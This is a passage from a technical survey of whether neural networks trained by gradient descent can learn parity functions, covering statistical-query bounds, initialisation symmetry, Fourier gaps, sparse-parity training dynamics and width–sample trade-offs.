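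The argument requires the noise to carry no information about S. In SGD it does carry such information, because the noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the population gradient, and the batch gradient comes from examples labelled by the target.

A small case makes this concrete. Suppose S = {1, 3}, the network's output is close to 0, and the entries of a single-example gradient are proportional to y, yx₁, yx₂ and yx₃, as they are for the bias and input weights of an active hidden unit. Each of the four numbers is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and any two of them are uncorrelated. This would be equally true for any other set with at least two positions. The population gradient is 0, so the whole gradient counts as noise. But multiplying three of the entries gives

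y · yx₁ · yx₃ = y·x₁x₃ = 1

on every example, because y = x₁x₃. For another set, a different product would always equal 1. Gaussian noise with the same average and the same correlations would contain no trace of S, whereas the actual noise determines it.

The strong claim holds if the gradients are population averages plus independent Gaussian noise, as in Abbe and Sandon's theorem, or if ρ is large enough to hide the sampling noise, as in the SQ regime of the 2021 theorem. Without such a condition it is false, because the emulation network is a counterexample at b = 1 and sample extraction gives one for every larger batch, given enough precision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the same distinction, noting that ordinary SGD has access to individual examples through its updates, and that these can contain exact combinatorial information.

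The strong reading also appears in research papers. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, write that SQ lower bounds "transfer directly to SGD". Their theorem covers a more restricted method. Each step changes a single weight, and the computer rounds the derivative for each example to a fixed number of bits before averaging. For random parities on k positions, they prove that such training needs a total number of examples of at least the order of

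√C(n, k) / 2^(number of bits).

Each step can then transfer only a few bits of information from an example to the weights, as in block-coordinate descent, whereas ordinary SGD changes every weight at once.

The bound also depends on how precisely the derivatives are rounded. For n = 60 and k = 30, the square root is about 3.4 × 10⁸. With 8 bits per derivative the bound is about 1.3 million examples, up to a constant factor, but with 32 bits it is less than one. For n = 100 and k = 50, the bound with 32 bits is still only about 74,000 examples.

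### Results from 2025 and 2026

The range between the two thresholds still appears to be open. Recent work mostly studies cases outside this range or does not use the SQ model.

Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, take the first course. They prove that if SGD can learn a family of functions under every input distribution, then a weighted sum of polynomially many random features can approximate most functions in the family. A random feature is a function drawn at random without looking at the data. Their proof uses the 2021 theorem to convert SGD into an SQ algorithm, so it requires bρ² to exceed a constant times a logarithm. At ρ = 0.001, each batch must again contain tens of millions of examples or more.

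In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) call the formal connection between SGD and the SQ model tenuous and show that the model can also be too pessimistic about easy problems. In their example, the label is one of the n input bits, and the learner has to find out which. They use a version of the model in which each reply is a vector and the tolerance τ limits the length of its error. An SQ algorithm may then need ½τ²n queries, which is 5,000 for a million bits and τ = 0.1. SGD on a simple sparse network only needs a number of steps proportional to log n.

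The difference comes from how the error is distributed across the entries. The natural query is the vector yx/√n, which has length 1. Its average is 1/√n at the hidden position and 0 everywhere else. With a million bits, the hidden entry is 0.001, so an adversary allowed an error of 0.1 can erase it. Sampling error is spread evenly over all million entries, so each gets very little, and the hidden entry stands out after a modest number of examples.

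Barzilai and Shamir also prove that plain SGD, with a batch size of 1 and no added noise or rounding, fails on certain targets. The targets are waves of the form sin(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length √n and the inputs are Gaussian. These are continuous relatives of parities, because their sign changes rapidly as u·x grows. The network has one hidden layer with Gaussian starting weights, and the learning rate is at most 1/n. For large enough n and any polynomial width, the loss almost certainly stays extremely close to its starting value for at least e^(n^(1/3)) steps, as long as the network's output does not become enormous. For n = 27,000, that is about 10¹³.

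The proof analyzes the sampling noise directly. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a random input multiplied by a number that depends on the label and the current weights. Although these numbers vary, the weights move almost like a random walk with no preferred direction, so the weights' alignment with u stays around 1/√n, as it would by chance. This argument uses the structure of an ordinary network. It does not apply to the emulation network because its designer chose the starting weights to make particular updates useful.

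The theorem about waves does not cover parities on random bits. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) describes the link between the SQ model and SGD as heuristic. The paper reports a strong belief, not a theorem, that ordinary networks trained by standard gradient methods cannot learn parities efficiently.

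## Why do ordinary networks fail on a parity that is fixed in advance?

Learning can also be harder in practice than the SQ theory suggests. The full parity is trivial for an SQ algorithm, but standard training usually fails on it. A learner designed for the full parity always succeeds, so an explanation has to involve some property of ordinary networks. The natural candidate is the initialisation, which is random and does not depend on the target.

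### Training that treats all positions alike

In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit has one weight for each input position, and the usual initialisation draws these weights independently from the same distribution. Swapping two positions in every input string therefore has the same effect as swapping the two matching weights in every unit. The swapped weights are as likely as the originals, and the gradients swap in the same way at every step, so training succeeds with the same probability on χ_S as on the parity of the swapped set. Andrew Ng used this kind of symmetry in 2004 to study how many examples a learner needs.

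*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) shows a limit on what training can do with a fixed target. Suppose an ordinary network could learn the parity of the first 25 positions out of 50. By symmetry, it would learn the parity of any other 25 positions equally well, so it would solve the random-parity problem for 1.3 × 10¹⁴ candidates, which noisy gradient descent can't do. Knowing the positions in advance doesn't help unless the designer builds that knowledge into the starting weights or the architecture.

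The strength of the argument depends on how many sets have the same size as S:

| k (out of n = 50) | Sets of that size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 19,600 |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 47 | 19,600 |
| 49 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 |

To cover targets other than parities, Abbe and Boix-Adserà define the *alignment* of a target. The versions of a target are the functions obtained by reordering the input positions, and also by flipping input signs if the weights are as likely to be positive as negative. The alignment is the largest average squared correlation that a single function can have with a random version. For a parity on k positions, the alignment is 1/C(n, k) by Parseval's theorem.

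Suppose training runs for T steps with learning rate γ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each update, and clipping keeps the gradient of the network's output no longer than R. For a target with alignment a, the probability that the squared loss ends up at least ε below its trivial value is at most

γR√(aT)/(2σ) + a/ε.

The trivial value is the loss of a network that always outputs 0, which is 1 for a parity.

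This is stronger than Abbe and Sandon's bound. For 60-bit strings, a million weights, a million steps and a learning rate of 0.01, their bound is useful only with noise of about 0.9 per step. With the same settings plus R = 1,000 and k = 30, the new bound limits the chance of any real progress to less than 0.5% with noise of only 0.003 per step. It is stronger mainly because the noise is independent across steps, so evidence about the target grows like √T, whereas the older proof allowed it to grow like T.

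For the full parity, the alignment is 1 and the bound is useless. Sign flips don't help, because flipping inputs either leaves the full parity unchanged or reverses its sign. The bound is nearly as weak for other very small or very large k. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that a fully connected network with independent, symmetric starting weights can beat the trivial loss by a polynomially small margin only if the target has a noticeable Fourier coefficient on a set of size at most C or at least n − C, for some constant C. For such targets, one hidden layer is enough, so extra depth doesn't change which targets can be learned in this weak sense.

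The distribution of Gaussian weights is also symmetric under rotation. But the theorem requires a symmetry that preserves the inputs, and rotating a bit string usually gives something that is not a bit string. *On the non-universality of deep learning* therefore left the hardness of the full parity with Gaussian weights as an open problem, and described a proof as a potentially significant advance.

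### A fixed function that is hard for plain SGD

The symmetry argument also applies to SGD on single examples, with no noise added to the gradients. The target is a fixed function, the number of ones in the string (x₁ + … + xₙ) modulo 8, with Gaussian noise added to the labels. Assuming that noisy parities are hard to learn, Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that a fully connected network with independent, symmetric starting weights cannot learn this function accurately in polynomial time.

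Sign flips do the work here. By symmetry, a network that learns the sum also learns it when an unknown set F of inputs has its signs reversed. Let c be the number of −1 terms in the altered sum, which then equals n − 2c. Counting gives

c = (ones in the string) + (size of F) − 2 × (ones in the string that lie in F).

The sum modulo 8 determines c modulo 4. Because the learner can see the first term and the second is a constant, it can use the sum to tell whether F contains an odd or even number of ones, which is the label of the parity on F. Conversely, a noisy label for the parity on a hidden half of the positions can be converted directly into a noisy value of the altered sum. A fast SGD run would therefore solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

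The full parity has no such hidden set, since flipping the signs of the inputs changes it only by an overall sign. Proving a result for the full parity requires analyzing the weights' behavior.

### Random threshold units barely correlate with a parity

Shoshani and Shamir solved the problem for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights, trained by noisy gradient descent on the population gradients of the linear loss −N̂(S). For any fixed S, including the full set, the loss stays exponentially close to 0 unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponential in k.

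Consider one hidden unit with input weights w, bias b and output weight u. The derivative of the loss with respect to its i-th input weight is

−u × the average of χ_S(x)·xᵢ over the strings on which the unit is active, counting the others as 0.

The product χ_S(x)·xᵢ is also a parity, on S with position i removed if it was in S and added if it was not. So each entry of this gradient is, up to the factor u, a Fourier coefficient of the *threshold function* that equals 1 when w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise.

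Some threshold functions have large coefficients. If all the weights are equal, the function is the majority vote, and for n = k = 101 its coefficient on the full set is about 0.04 in absolute value. With Gaussian weights the picture is completely different. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for b = 0 the squared coefficient on any set of k positions, averaged over w, is less than

6·exp(−k/4).

At k = 100, this is about 8 in 10¹¹, whereas the square of 0.04 is 0.0016, so the majority vote is extremely unusual among threshold functions.

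The proof is short. A squared average over x equals an average over two independent strings x and y, so the quantity to bound is the average of

χ_S(x)·χ_S(y) × the probability that w·x and w·y are both positive.

Because w is Gaussian, this probability depends only on the angle between x and y, and it equals ½ − arccos(x·y/n)/(2π). Expand the arccosine in powers of x·y/n, and the j-th power becomes a sum of products of at most j different factors xᵢyᵢ. If a product misses some position in S, its average against χ_S(x)·χ_S(y) is 0, so all powers below k average to 0. The remaining terms are tiny because x·y/n is usually around 1/√n for random strings, and they raise it to the power k or higher.

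### From small gradients to a failed run

A gradient that is small for most weights could still guide training if the weights reached one of the exceptions, such as equal weights on S. To rule this out, Shoshani and Shamir compare the real run with an altered one in which any gradient shorter than e^(−k/18) is replaced by 0.

In the altered run, the weights follow a pure random walk until they reach a place with a larger gradient. A Gaussian random walk that starts from a Gaussian point stays Gaussian, so the estimate above applies at every step, and the chance of being at such a place at a given step is at most e^(−k/18). Over T steps these chances add up to about T·e^(−k/18). The real and altered runs differ only by gradient updates that are tiny compared with the noise, so their outcomes have nearly the same probabilities. The trained network is therefore distributed almost like the endpoint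 of a random walk, and a random network has almost no correlation with χ_S.

The theorem's constants are far from what experiments show. It requires n ≥ 30 and

k ≥ 72·ln(5·M·n·σ²·(T + 1)),

with a similar condition on 6·M·n·σ, where M is the number of hidden units and σ is the standard deviation of both the noise and the starting weights. For 1,000 hidden units, 10,000 steps and σ = 0.01, the theorem first applies to the full parity at about 1,120 bits. With a learning rate of 0.01, it then guarantees failure with a probability of about 1 − 10⁻²³. Smaller σ lowers the threshold, but the guarantee also needs T·e^(−k/18) to be below 1, which for 10,000 steps means more than 166 positions. Ordinary networks fail on random parities of about 30 bits.

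The gap seems to come from the proof. For the full parity on 3, 5, 7 and 9 bits, with no bias, exact calculation gives an average squared coefficient of about 0.022, 0.0036, 0.0007 and 0.00015, a roughly fivefold drop for every two extra bits. The bound 6·exp(−k/4) falls by only 40 per cent for every two extra bits, and it exceeds ¼, the maximum possible value, until k reaches 13.

The linear loss is a bigger restriction. With the squared loss, the average of N(x)² makes each hidden unit's gradient depend on the other units, so the weights may not stay evenly spread in all directions, as the proof requires. Shoshani and Shamir can handle the squared loss only for a single ReLU unit, where the extra term shrinks the weights towards 0 without changing their direction. One unit cannot compute a parity, but for even k ≥ 4 there are weights that bring its loss down to 1 − 1/(8k²) or lower, which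 is 0.9999875 at k = 100. Noisy gradient descent doesn't find even this improvement for large k, because its loss stays within about (T + 2 + γ√T/σ)·e^(−k/18) of 1.

Their proof does not cover SGD on actual examples either, because sampling noise depends on the current weights and is not evenly spread. They conjecture that parities are hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of architectures, but leave open what that class is.

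### Why weights of +1 and −1 make the full parity easy

The random-walk argument depends on the starting weights being Gaussian. Abbe and colleagues trained a network that learned the full parity on 50 bits from Rademacher weights. They also proved that learning the full parity takes polynomial time from Rademacher weights and fails from Gaussian weights.

The reason is an identity. If every weight of a unit is +1 or −1, let c be the number of positions where x and w disagree. Then w·x = n − 2c, and

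χ(x)·χ(w) = (−1)^c,

where χ is the full parity and χ(w) is the product of the unit's weights. The number w·x therefore determines the parity of x, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. In effect, each unit counts disagreements with its own random string, which is as useful here as counting ones.

For n = 4 and no bias, the 16 strings behave as follows.

| Disagreements c | Strings | w·x | ReLU output | χ(x)·χ(w) |
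|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | +1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | 0 | +1 |

The average of the ReLU output times χ(x)·χ(w), which we call Δ, is (4 − 8)/16 = −¼. Its magnitude shrinks only like 1/√n as n grows, and is still about 0.057 at n = 50.

One step of gradient descent is then enough. Abbe and colleagues freeze the hidden layer, start all the output weights at 0 and use the linear loss, which they call the correlation loss. The first step sets the output weight of unit i to γ·Δ·χ(wᵢ), so the network computes

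γ·Δ·Σ χ(wᵢ)·[wᵢ·x + b]₊.

Over random choices of wᵢ, each term of the sum averages Δ·χ(x). With M hidden units, the output therefore averages γ·M·Δ²·χ(x), which always has the right sign. Individual terms vary, so the network needs enough units for the average to outweigh this variation on all 2ⁿ strings. The proof uses on the order of n⁴ ReLU units, or n² if each unit's output is capped at 5. SGD with any batch size reaches the same result in polynomially many steps, with a bound on the order of n³ steps for the capped units.

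The argument extends to parities where S omits a constant number a of positions. The omitted positions change the count slightly, so the required number of units rises to n^(4 + 2⌈a/2⌉). The argument cannot extend to k = n/2 for noisy gradient descent, because Rademacher weights have the same symmetry between positions as any other independent weights.

With Gaussian weights, the 10¹⁵ strings on 50 bits give values of w·x far less than a billionth apart, and strings of odd and even parity are thoroughly mixed among them. A unit that responds smoothly to w·x, or whose response has a single bend, cannot separate the odd strings from the even ones.

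### Measuring the start of training

Abbe and colleagues prove the negative result using *gradient alignment*, which is the squared distance between the population gradient for the target and the population gradient for coin-flip labels, averaged over the random starting weights. Unlike cross-predictability, it is defined for a single target, together with a particular network, initialisation scheme and loss.

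Their theorem covers noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss, on any network whose last layer is linear. Suppose the gradient alignment is at most ε, both at the starting weights and after adding as much Gaussian noise to them as training itself will add. After T steps, the accuracy is at most

½ + T√ε/(2σ),

where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient. For 10,000 steps and σ = 0.001, an ε of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ keeps the accuracy within one percentage point of guessing.

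For one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and any fixed parity with k ≥ n/2, they prove that ε is exponentially small in n. Such training therefore does no better than chance unless the number of units, the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large. The theorem gives no explicit constants, so we can't use it to find the string length at which training starts to fail. Shoshani and Shamir give constants and also cover smaller k, but both theorems rely on the correlation loss. With this loss, training on coin-flip labels is easy to analyze because the average gradient is 0 and the weights move at random.

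Abbe and colleagues also tested how much Gaussian noise they could add to Rademacher weights before learning stopped. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of that noise for weights of size 1.

| Noise in each weight | Learning the full parity |
|---|---|
| None | Polynomial time |
| Up to a constant divided by n | Polynomial time (proved for the hinge loss) |
| Between that and some constant | Unknown |
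| Above that constant | No better than chance (proved for the correlation loss) |

The count explains the second row. Noise of size C/n in each of n weights shifts w·x by at most about C on any string, while neighbouring values of the count are 2 apart. With noise of constant size in each weight, the typical shift grows like √n and eventually exceeds that gap.

### The experiments

Abbe and colleagues ran their 50-bit experiments with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units, a learning rate of 0.01 and seven random seeds for each setting. Small amounts of noise that still allowed some learning at 50 bits did more harm at 100, 150 and 200 bits. This suggests that any constant amount of noise prevents learning once the input is long enough, though the theorem covers only large amounts.

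The pattern was similar with a fixed training set, and with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the squared loss. It also held with uniform instead of Gaussian noise, where networks learned for n = 50 at a standard deviation of 0.1 but not at 1. When Abbe and colleagues trained only the output layer, with batches of 1,024, about n² clipped units were enough for perfect accuracy, but about n² ordinary ReLU units were not. They suspect that the true requirement is nearer n³ or n^3.5 than their bound of n⁴.

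They also measured gradient alignment for a single unit with the hinge loss, which the theorem doesn't cover, on strings of up to 40 bits. The alignment fell polynomially with Rademacher weights and faster than any polynomial with Gaussian weights. Training the unit on random labels for two or five steps did not raise the alignment. If that holds in general, the negative result should extend to the hinge loss, but nobody has proved this.

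The initialisation made no significant difference for parities on 3 or 5 of 50 positions. The hard part of these tasks is finding the relevant positions, and independent random starts contain no information about them.

### Flat regions without bad local minima

Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change of the weights raises the loss. It can also fail in a nearly flat region, where the loss does slope downward but too slightly for training to follow. The Gaussian results suggest the second, and Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) prove something similar for a different kind of model in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*.

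Their model is a *tree tensor network*, which for the full parity is a binary tree with n − 1 nodes, where n is a power of two. Each input bit enters at the bottom as the pair (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each node combines the two pairs it receives into a new pair, using a trainable table of eight numbers. If every table contains the rule for adding two bits modulo 2, the root outputs the parity of the whole string. For n = 64, the tree has 504 weights.

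Furman and colleagues study the squared loss averaged over all inputs, for any target that the tree can represent. They prove that a local minimum fits the target exactly if its weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this condition if the starting weights satisfy it. Even without the condition, a path leads from any point that doesn't fit the target exactly to a lower loss, and the loss never rises along the way. The team checked the main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

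For the full parity, the difficulty shows up at the point where every table entry is ½. The network then gives equal weight to "odd" and "even" for every string. This is a *saddle point*, where the gradient is 0 but some directions eventually lead down. At an ordinary saddle, moving a distance r lowers the loss by an amount of order r². Here, close to the point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

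r^(n/2 + 1).

At this point, the output of each of the n/2 bottom nodes does not depend on its two bits, and the root does not distinguish odd from even. The network's output can start to correlate with the full parity only when all of these nodes have changed, so the correlation is a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. This is where the exponent comes from, and for n = 64 it is 33. If the loss fell exactly like r³³, gradient descent with tiny steps would need about two million units of time to leave this point when starting at a distance of 0.5, and about 10²⁸ when starting at a distance of 0.1.

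Furman and colleagues do not prove that training on the full parity comes near this point or spends exponentially long there, and the bound holds only within some unspecified distance of it. They cite Kearns's hardness theorem for the model, but that theorem does not cover a single fixed parity. The tree has no connections outside its fixed branches, so its lack of bad local minima does not automatically carry over to a fully connected ReLU network.

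## How do ordinary networks learn sparse parities?

When k is small, only about nᵏ sets have size k, so neither the SQ bound nor the symmetry argument rules out an ordinary network finding the right one in a reasonable time. Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks do learn such parities, and that the computation needed grows with n and k roughly as the SQ bound predicts.

### Fifteen networks on short strings

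"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" (Barak et al., 2022) reports training fifteen networks with plain SGD on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, where the label was the parity of k = 2, 3 or 4 of the bits. Six of the networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either the ReLU activation or the power zᵏ. Eight had a single hidden unit with an oscillating activation, such as a sine wave, which can compute a parity by itself. The last, called a PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the input together.

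Barak and colleagues trained each network on batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 fresh examples, with three kinds of random starting weights (uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher) and three loss functions. For each combination, they tried four learning rates, with 25 runs at each. A combination passed if at least five of the 25 runs at one of these rates labelled all 8,192 test strings correctly within 100,000 steps. Every combination passed. This is a lenient test, but training was very reliable with large enough batches. Networks with only k hidden units, and a small transformer trained with Adam, were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

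The smallest ReLU network had about 320 weights for 30-bit strings. There are 27,405 parities on four of 30 positions, and Barak and colleagues show that a weighted sum of so few fixed features cannot fit all of them unless its weights are large. SGD must therefore have adapted the hidden layer to the target.

Accuracy typically stays near 50 per cent for a long time and then rises abruptly to 100. The exceptions were networks with 100 or 1,000 units and the activation zᵏ, whose error fell steadily from the start.

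The team measured median training times over 1,000 runs, for strings of n = 10 to 40 bits and k from 2 to 8. For short strings, the number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. For longer strings, the exponent was larger. They suggest this happens because the weights drift while the gradient signal is still accumulating, so later gradients no longer measure the same thing as earlier ones.

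### The Fourier gap

The evidence comes from each hidden unit's gradient. With the linear loss, each entry of a ReLU unit's gradient is, as before, proportional to a Fourier coefficient of the unit's threshold function. This is the coefficient on S with the entry's position removed (k − 1 positions) if that position is relevant, and on S with it added (k + 1 positions) if it is irrelevant.

Coefficients on smaller sets tend to be larger, so the gradient entries for positions in S are usually larger than the rest. Barak and colleagues say that a function has a *Fourier gap* of γ at S if its coefficient on every set made by removing one position from S is at least γ larger in absolute value than its coefficient on every set made by adding one. If each entry of the measured gradient is within γ/2 of its true value, the k largest entries are exactly those for the positions in S. Reaching that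 accuracy takes on the order of (log n)/γ² examples.

If a unit's weights are all 1, its threshold function is essentially the majority vote. By symmetry, the majority has the same coefficient on every set of k − 1 positions. There are about n^(k−1) such sets, and the squares of their coefficients add up to at most 1, so each coefficient is at most of order n^(−(k−1)/2). When k is even, the coefficients reach this order and are larger than those on k + 1 positions by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1). The gap between the two sizes is therefore of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and about n^(k−1) examples are enough to find S. Rademacher weights give coefficients of the same sizes, since they change only the signs.

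The proof shows that the majority's gap is at least 0.03·(n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2). This bound is loose. For n = 51 and k = 4, it gives 0.00008, while the exact gap is 0.0021.

### Fifty bits, three of them relevant

For odd k, the unit also needs a bias. Flipping the sign of every input flips the majority vote, so the vote's coefficients on sets of even size are 0. These include the relevant sets for k = 3, which have two and four positions. With n = 50, a bias of −7 works well. It makes the unit active when at least 29 of the 50 inputs are +1, which happens for 16 per cent of strings.

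| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Gradient entry at each of the 3 relevant positions | 0.0050 |
| Gradient entry at each of the 47 other positions | 0.0002 |
| Sampling error with 1 example | 0.40 |
| Sampling error with 10,000 examples | 0.0040 |
| Sampling error with 200,000 examples | 0.0009 |

With 10,000 examples, the relevant entries are barely larger than the sampling error. With 200,000, they are more than five times larger, while the largest of the 47 others rarely exceeds three times the error, so S can be identified almost every time. Since n^(k−1) is 2,500 here, 200,000 examples is 80 times that number, a large constant factor. The formula still describes how the requirement grows with n, and strings of 100 bits would need about four times as many examples. Gaussian elimination needs 60 examples at n = 50.

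The examples can also be spread over many batches. With a batch size of 1, each relevant weight drifts by 0.005 per step, in units of the learning rate, and moves at random by about 0.4. After t steps, the drift adds up to 0.005t and the random movement to about 0.4√t. The two are equal after roughly 6,500 steps, and after 200,000 the drift is clearly larger, provided the weights have not moved far enough to change the gradient. The network therefore makes progress during the plateau, although its accuracy does not show it.

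### From the right positions to the right function

The network must compute the parity as well as find S. Barak and colleagues prove that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can do both when k is even, n is odd and the starting weights are Rademacher. The first step uses a batch of order nᵏ and enough weight decay to erase the starting weights, leaving only the gradient. Each weight at a relevant position then has a size close to 1/(2k), and the others are much smaller.

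If a unit's weights on the bits in S all have the same sign, its output depends almost only on the number of ones in S. A few such units with different biases can be combined into the zigzag function of that number that computes the parity, and training the output weights alone finds the right combination. A random unit has the required signs and bias with probability about 1/(k·2ᵏ), so the network needs on the order of k·2ᵏ units, regardless of the string's length.

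The theorem requires much larger batches than the experiments used, and it doesn't cover uniform or Gaussian weights. Barak and colleagues computed the gaps for those weights exactly at n = 15 by going through all 32,768 strings. A fair share of random units had gaps comparable to the majority function's. This is compatible with the failure of Gaussian weights on the full parity, because the units' Fourier coefficients shrink exponentially with k, which is only two to four here.

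### Why accuracy jumps

A simplified PolyNet shows why steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Split the input into k blocks, each containing one relevant position, and let the network output the product of k weighted sums, one per block. With the linear loss, the population gradient is 0 for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight it equals, up to sign, the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If these weights all start at 1 and take infinitely small steps, their common value v obeys

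dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 4 the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which is only 1.41 at t = 0.25 and becomes infinite at t = 0.5. Meanwhile, the irrelevant weights in each block add noise to the block's sum. With n = 400, each block has 100 positions and the noise has a typical size of 10. When v reaches about 5, 96 per cent of the training time has passed and the error is still 49 per cent.

Barak and colleagues prove that this fraction approaches 1 as n grows, for any k of at least 3. They also prove that SGD learns such parities at any batch size, even 1, with a suitable learning-rate schedule. Their bound on the number of steps is of order (n/k)^(2k−1), far above n^(k−1).

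### Evidence against random search

A network might also find the right set by random search. This too would take about nᵏ attempts, so the scaling alone can't rule it out. But random search sometimes succeeds early. With 19,600 possible sets of three positions out of 50, random guessing takes a median of about 13,600 guesses, but one search in a hundred succeeds within the first 197. Barak and colleagues recorded training times over a million runs and saw no successes near the start.

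They repeated runs from the same starting weights with different random examples. Training times were similar within each group and differed much more between groups, so most of the variation comes from the initialisation. They also varied the width from one unit to three million for k = 3 and n = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Training times levelled off as the width grew, whereas random search would keep getting faster with more units searching in parallel. Extra units mostly eliminated the slowest runs.

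The most direct evidence came from the network's weights. The weights at relevant positions grew gradually during the plateau. The largest change in any weight since the start of training was enough to distinguish a run on real labels from a run on random labels, even while both had 50 per cent accuracy.

The networks are also unlikely to be doing a hidden form of Gaussian elimination. A network with 100 ReLU units learned parities of three bits out of 50 with up to 49 per cent of the labels wrong, which elimination cannot do. Wrong labels at that rate shrink the useful part of the gradient to 2 per cent of its size, but with about 2,500 times as many examples, training can still identify the relevant positions.

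### Matching the SQ bound with sign SGD

About n^(k−1) examples are enough to find S, but the theorem on ReLU networks uses about n^(k+1) to train the whole network. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the total to n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, by training with *sign SGD*, which moves each weight by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction.

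Their network has on the order of 2^(ck) hidden units, for some constant c, with Rademacher initial weights, the activation zᵏ and output weights fixed at +1 or −1. This activation makes the Fourier gap cleaner because its derivative is kz^(k−1), and (w·x)^(k−1) is a sum of products of at most k − 1 different inputs. The derivative's Fourier coefficient on any k + 1 positions is therefore exactly 0, so the population gradient is 0 at every irrelevant position. At a relevant position i, the gradient's initial size is k!, and its sign depends on the output weight and the other k − 1 relevant weights.

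For n = 50 and k = 3, the relevant entries have size 6, and one example contributes a random term of about 258. Averaging over about 1,850 examples reduces the random term to the size of the relevant entries, compared with 6,500 examples for the ReLU unit above.

The update ignores any entry smaller than a threshold. Writing s for the sign of the step, with s = 0 below the threshold, η for the learning rate and λ for the weight decay, each weight becomes

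(1 − λη)·w + η·s.

Take λ = 1. Irrelevant weights have s = 0 and are multiplied by 1 − η at each step. In about half of the units, the gradient agrees with the starting signs of the relevant weights, so these weights stay at +1 or −1. In the other units, the gradient opposes those signs, and the relevant weights shrink until the gradient falls below the threshold. After a number of steps proportional to log n, the surviving units depend only on S. For k = 3 there are eight sign patterns, and a network with one unit of each pattern outputs exactly 48 times the label.

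Each example gives one gradient entry for each of roughly 2^(ck)·n weights. Kou and colleagues count each entry as a query, so the total over all examples is of order nᵏ for fixed k, which matches the SQ lower bound. Their theorem requires k to be at most of order √n. The network also gets some help from its activation, zᵏ, because choosing it requires the designer to know how many positions are relevant.

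Ordinary networks probably need at least about n^(k−1) steps of SGD on fresh examples to learn a parity of k out of n bits, when k is at least 2. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes this as a conjecture about fully connected networks of bounded size with rotationally symmetric starting weights. Researchers have proved it only under extra assumptions, such as noisy gradient descent on the population gradient.

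### Wider networks can use fewer examples

The SQ bound limits a product of several costs, so a learner can save on one by spending more on another. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, state this for networks. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the size of an adversarial error in each gradient entry and δ a probability. If

rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½·C(n, k),

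then for some parity on k positions, the whole run is independent of the target with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Sampling errors have size τ when a batch contains about 1/τ² examples, so the four costs are data, width, time and luck.

Their positive results show that a wider network can learn from fewer examples. Each hidden unit starts with weights of 1 at s random positions and 0 elsewhere. If those positions include all of S, the unit behaves as if the string were only s bits long, and the relevant positions can be detected after about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 25, about one unit in 310 includes all of S, and it needs 64 times fewer examples than a unit connected to every position. A network with a few thousand units will almost certainly contain some of these units.

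The table compares the proven resource requirements, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on k and the target accuracy. The last column gives the query count as Kou and colleagues compute it.

| Result | Hidden units | Examples | Steps | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | independent of n | n^(k+1) | n | n^(k+2) |
| Edelman and colleagues | (n/s)ᵏ | n²·s^(k−1) | constant | n^(k+2) |
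| Kou and colleagues | independent of n | n^(k−1) | log n | nᵏ |

For constant s, the method of Edelman and colleagues needs only about n² examples for any k, but it requires nᵏ units. They believe clipping the gradients would remove the factor n². If s is smaller than k, units can start with part of S, so training needs to find only the rest. For that case, they have proved only that one step creates a part of the network that approximately computes the parity.

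They also made about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and fixed training sets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. With enough units, they reached perfect accuracy on new strings after training on far fewer than nᵏ examples. Starting each unit with only two non-zero weights helped further. These findings don't conflict with the levelling-off that Barak and colleagues saw, because the networks in that study received fresh examples at every step and so were never short of data.

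Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that adding units helps only if they compute different things. They define an *effective width*, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate everything the hidden units compute. For a broad class of learners with noisy gradients, they show that a sparse parity becomes detectable when

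(effective width) × (fresh examples) ≈ n^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors. For n = 100 and k = 4 the product is about a million, so 10,000 examples would call for an effective width of around 100. Below this line, the oracle can answer 0 to every query whatever the target is, and the hidden layer never starts to move.

### Memorising first and generalising later

All the counts for fresh examples include every new string the learner sees. In practice, training often goes through one fixed set many times, and a network may fit the training labels perfectly while doing no better than chance on new strings. Much later, its accuracy on new strings suddenly rises. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

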